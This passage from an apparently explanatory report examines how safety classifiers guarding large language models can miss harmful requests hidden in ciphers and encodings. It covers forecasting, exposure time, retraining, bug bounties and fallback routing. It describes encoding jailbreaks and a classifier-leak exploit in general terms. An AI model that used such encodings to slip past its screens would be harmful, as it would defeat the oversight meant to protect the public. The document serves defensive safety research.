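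The screen's failures are also useful data if it belongs to the same model family as the larger model, as Anthropic's Haiku-based screens do. A developer could give the small model hints, measure how much help it needs with each cipher, and use the results to predict which ciphers the larger model will be able to read. The screen still couldn't make this forecast itself in use, because it receives only the encoded messages, while the developer has the plaintext.

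### A backtest on past models

Forecasters can test their methods without waiting for new models by predicting results for existing ones. Suppose a developer has released three generations of models. Forecasters would choose a few dozen encodings, including some newly invented ones that can't be in any training data, and write new harmless sentences to encode. They would test the first two generations on these sentences, at several model sizes if possible, and use the results to choose a forecasting method. They would record their predictions for the third generation before running it.

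The predictions need to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will read exactly the encodings the last one could. This can be hard. If the new model reads only four more of 40 encodings than its predecessor, the rule is wrong four times and gets a Brier score of 0.10. Testers should therefore report a separate score for the encodings the older model failed to read, since these are the possible new channels. They should also include models from several developers, because similar ciphers tend to become readable together, so 40 encodings may provide far fewer than 40 independent results.

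Researchers can use harmless sentences to test predictions about decoding, and harmless questions to test predictions about how useful the answers remain. To test predictions about whether a model will refuse harmful requests or a screen will catch them, developers would have to backtest privately, using harmful requests and the screens they had in place at the time.

Published studies cover parts of this backtest. Zhu and colleagues ran the same ciphers on several Claude models, but described the trend afterwards instead of predicting it. Ruan and colleagues published forecasts before the newer models came out, but for general tasks, only a couple of which resemble decoding. Panfilov's team held back the newest models as a test, but studied persuasion rather than ciphers. None of the three predicted how a new model would do on a range of encodings and then scored the predictions.

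## Keeping the screen up to date as the guarded model improves

A forecast of new channels helps only if the developer can fix the screen in time. *Exposure time* is the number of days on which users can reach a guarded model that reads an encoding while its screen misses harmful requests in it:

exposure = date of the fix − date of release (or zero, if the fix comes first)

If the model gains the ability after release, the count starts on that day instead. This could happen when the developer gives the model a code interpreter, lets it reason for longer or allows customers to fine-tune it.

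Suppose a new model can read a cipher that its screen can't, and retraining the screen takes 10 days.

| Developer finds the channel | Retrained screen is ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after release | 40 days after release | 40 days |
| 5 days before release | 5 days after release | 5 days |
| 20 days before release | 10 days before release | None |

In the first case, halving the retraining time would cut exposure by 5 days, while finding the channel 20 days sooner would cut it by 20. Blocking all text in that cipher the day after finding the channel would also reduce exposure, from 40 days to 31, but would cause more false positives until the new screen is ready.

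### How long two real updates took

The best-documented emergency update was to the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and it didn't involve an encoding. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers got past its safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. On June 30 it announced a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it restored access the next day.

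The retraining therefore took at most 18 days. Public exposure lasted only about three days because the model was offline for the rest of that time, but it could have lasted three weeks if access had continued. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, so the suspension was not simply the company's own safety precaution. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix was quick, but the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

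Anthropic reported in August that a planned update to Fable 5's biology screen took "several weeks". Staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless content, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. A careful fix for a new encoding could involve many of the same steps, although this update narrowed the screen rather than closing a gap.

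The biology update could take weeks without exposing anyone because Anthropic had launched the model with a very broad screen. Users had more false positives in the meantime, but the company estimated that waiting for a more precise screen would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A developer could treat unfamiliar encodings the same way, by blocking them at launch and allowing each one when the screen can read it.

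### Writing the training data before the attack

Developers can prepare a screen for many disguises at once by generating its training data. For the original *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues started with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers on each topic. The researchers then translated these texts, rephrased them and applied known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at a time.

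Encodings suit this method well because a program can encode a text exactly without changing its meaning, so the label still applies. A developer that encodes each of 100,000 labelled exchanges in 20 ways gets two million more examples without new labelling. The harmless exchanges need encoding too, or the classifier will learn to treat all encoded text as harmful.

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations missing from the training data. The guarded system blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Classifiers trained on more kinds of transformation generally did better. However, the 95% figure covers a mixture of jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers caught an unseen cipher.

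In this test, the researchers dropped any prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a version of the model without safety training. Although this made sense for measuring the risk at the time, it also removed encodings that the current model couldn't read but its successor might. Developers should keep those prompts and run them again on each new model.

Second, the output classifier did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers suggest that some unfamiliar jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, and that these poor answers looked more suspicious. As the jailbreak tax falls, output classifiers will benefit less from this effect.

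### Retraining from a few examples

When an attack gets through, a developer may have only one or two examples to learn from. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether that is enough. They started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter screening model, on these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts.

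Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the screen hadn't seen. The screen refused harmless requests only slightly more often. Much of the drop in attack success came from the imitations. Averaged over familiar and unseen variants, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the imitations and about 1.3% with the full set.

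For one of the six jailbreaks, a cipher attack, the screen was trained on examples in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII, which represents characters as numbers, and then tested on Morse code. Another attack used Base64 or leetspeak only in its unseen variant. The 15-fold reduction averages these with attacks that involved role play or long prompts, so it is encouraging but does not measure how well rapid retraining generalizes to new encodings.

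Peng and colleagues also found that the model writing the imitations sometimes strayed from the request it was supposed to disguise. In one example, a message in character codes decoded to something noticeably different from the intended request. A developer can avoid this problem with encodings by writing the requests first and having a program encode them.

The harder problem is noticing the attack. The study assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after the model had sent them, for example with a slower check that takes too much compute to run live. If the answer is in a cipher that the slower check can't read either, the developer has no example to learn from. It could help to run the guarded model itself over stored conversations, with instructions to decode anything unusual, because it can read whatever it was able to answer.

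Such a search needs stored conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks. Under this policy, a developer can search all traffic since release only if it discovers the channel within 30 days. By day 40, the first ten days of traffic have been deleted. There are also exceptions to the policy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible customers can for now use the model without any data retention.

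Even a fast response comes too late to prevent harm from the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues conclude that responding quickly works best when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs a long series of answers, and that it may be inadequate when a single answer could cause substantial harm.

### Paying people to look

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can help a developer find a channel sooner. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour of testing.

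Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this early system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was much too strict for a company to sell. One apparent success exploited a fault that retraining the classifier wouldn't have fixed. The surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in later bounties found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question from the older system, which had separate input and output classifiers. These took an average of 27 hours' work each. The only such jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Serious vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find. A skilled person can work 30 hours in a week, so a bounty that opens a month before release leaves time for retraining.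 However, these averages include only people who succeeded, and most participants found nothing.

A general bounty can miss encodings because participants look for whatever earns the reward most easily. Participants in the first one tried encoding schemes, but the most successful reports mostly involved rewording the questions to sound innocent or eliciting very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. A developer could offer a separate reward for any encoding that the guarded model reads and the screen misses, and let participants demonstrate it with harmless text.

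Outsiders also need somewhere to report what they find after release. Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out that it doesn't pay researchers or cover biological or chemical weapons. The article also says that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A researcher who finds a channel in one of those developers' models may have no obvious way to prompt a fix.

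### Rebuilding the screen on a newer small model

Retraining helps a screen detect particular attacks, but replacing its underlying model with a more capable one may improve how well it interprets text in general. When Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from models of five sizes, the larger classifiers were consistently more robust, and the larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

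Anthropic has made such a replacement at least once, when Cunningham and colleagues moved from Haiku 3.5 in their exchange classifier to Haiku 4.5 in the cascade. Robustness stayed about the same, and the newer classifier needed about a third of the computing power, helped by other efficiency improvements. But both systems guarded the same model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a new small model can keep up with a new large one.

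Older results suggest that small models catch up on familiar ciphers. On a three-place shift cipher, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 76 points in McCoy and colleagues' 2023 tests. In Maskey and colleagues' tests of the next generation, GPT-4o led the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini by only 32 points, although the two studies used different texts and prompts.

Changes in the jailbreak tax similarly suggest that Claude Sonnet may be catching up with the larger Opus. The tax fell by almost six points between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but by less than half a point between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The study included only one Haiku model, the size Anthropic uses for screening, so it can't show whether Haiku is catching up too.

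Any fixed list of ciphers will eventually make the gap look smaller. The large model reaches nearly perfect scores first and has no room to improve, and then the small one closes in. Meanwhile the large model may have learned ciphers that aren't on the list. The number that matters to an attacker is how many encodings the guarded model can read and the screen can't, which depends on two rates:

encodings in the gap = new encodings the guarded model learns per year × years the screen lags behind

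The gap between the guarded model and the screen can widen even while small models keep improving. If the guarded model learns eight new encodings a year and the screen, a smaller model, learns each one 18 months later, the guarded model can read 12 encodings that the screen can't. If the guarded model starts learning 16 a year and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 24. No published study seems to have measured, across successive generations, both how fast guarded models learn new encodings and how quickly small models catch up, so it is unknown whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

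Developers can fine-tune small models on these encodings instead of waiting for them to learn the encodings in pretraining. He and colleagues taught ciphers to a small model this way, which suggests that such models often lack practice rather than capacity. The lag for a known encoding could then be as short as the time it takes to generate the data and retrain. The lag is longer for an encoding that nobody has thought to include, because someone has to find it first.

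### What developers test before release

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 describes several tests. Participants in an external bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across most harmful requests in a field. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a simple offensive task and could go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked it. The UK AI Security Institute had only a short time with the system but made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

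Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company widened the *safety margin*, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. Despite the wider margin, the classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, so widening the margin need not increase false alarms if the classifier also improves.

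These results combine many kinds of jailbreak. The launch announcement doesn't specify how many of the 30 public techniques were encodings, and the improvement OpenAI reported in Astra's refusals wasn't specific to encodings. An overall pass rate can be high even when one channel is still open. If 29 techniques fail completely and one works half the time, the average success rate is below 2%, but an attacker can simply use the one that works.

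A more informative test would report, for each encoding and language, the guarded model's decoding accuracy and the shares of harmful and harmless messages that the screen blocks. The developer could keep the names of the encodings private and publish only how many have a large gap between decoding accuracy and the share of harmful messages blocked. The developer would already have some of this data, since the Fable 5.1 system card includes two tests of the model's knowledge in different languages.

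Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, gives each jailbreak a level from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Reviewers can raise the level if the jailbreak relies on a basic capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. An encoding that the guarded model reads fluently and the screen can't learn quickly would seem to qualify for a higher level.

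### Sending doubtful requests to a weaker model

Besides allowing or refusing a request, a screen can pass it to a second model. When Fable 5.2's classifiers flag a message in most Claude applications, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). At Fable 5's launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. Google DeepMind uses a second model to classify the prompts its probes are least certain about.

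Switching to an older model makes false positives less harmful, because a user with a harmless question still gets an answer. A developer can therefore use a more cautious screen. Refusing every exchange with unreadable encoded text could triple the false positive rate, as in the earlier example. Sending those exchanges to an older model would leave the refusal rate almost unchanged, and many of the users would notice little difference.

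The method also suits encodings because an older model is less likely to be able to read a newly opened channel, and even if it can, its dangerous capabilities are weaker. But the older model isn't automatically safer. Handa and colleagues found that when two models decode a cipher equally well, the smaller one tends to comply more often. The developer should check that the older model's own safeguards cover the encodings it can read.

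According to Anthropic's published descriptions, a switch happens when a classifier detects a sensitive subject, not when it fails to understand the text. Extending the switch to unreadable messages would need a separate trigger, such as a filter that recognises encoded text. That trigger could be ready on the day of release, before the screen has been trained to read the new encodings. The developer could then remove the trigger for each encoding once the screen has learned to read it.
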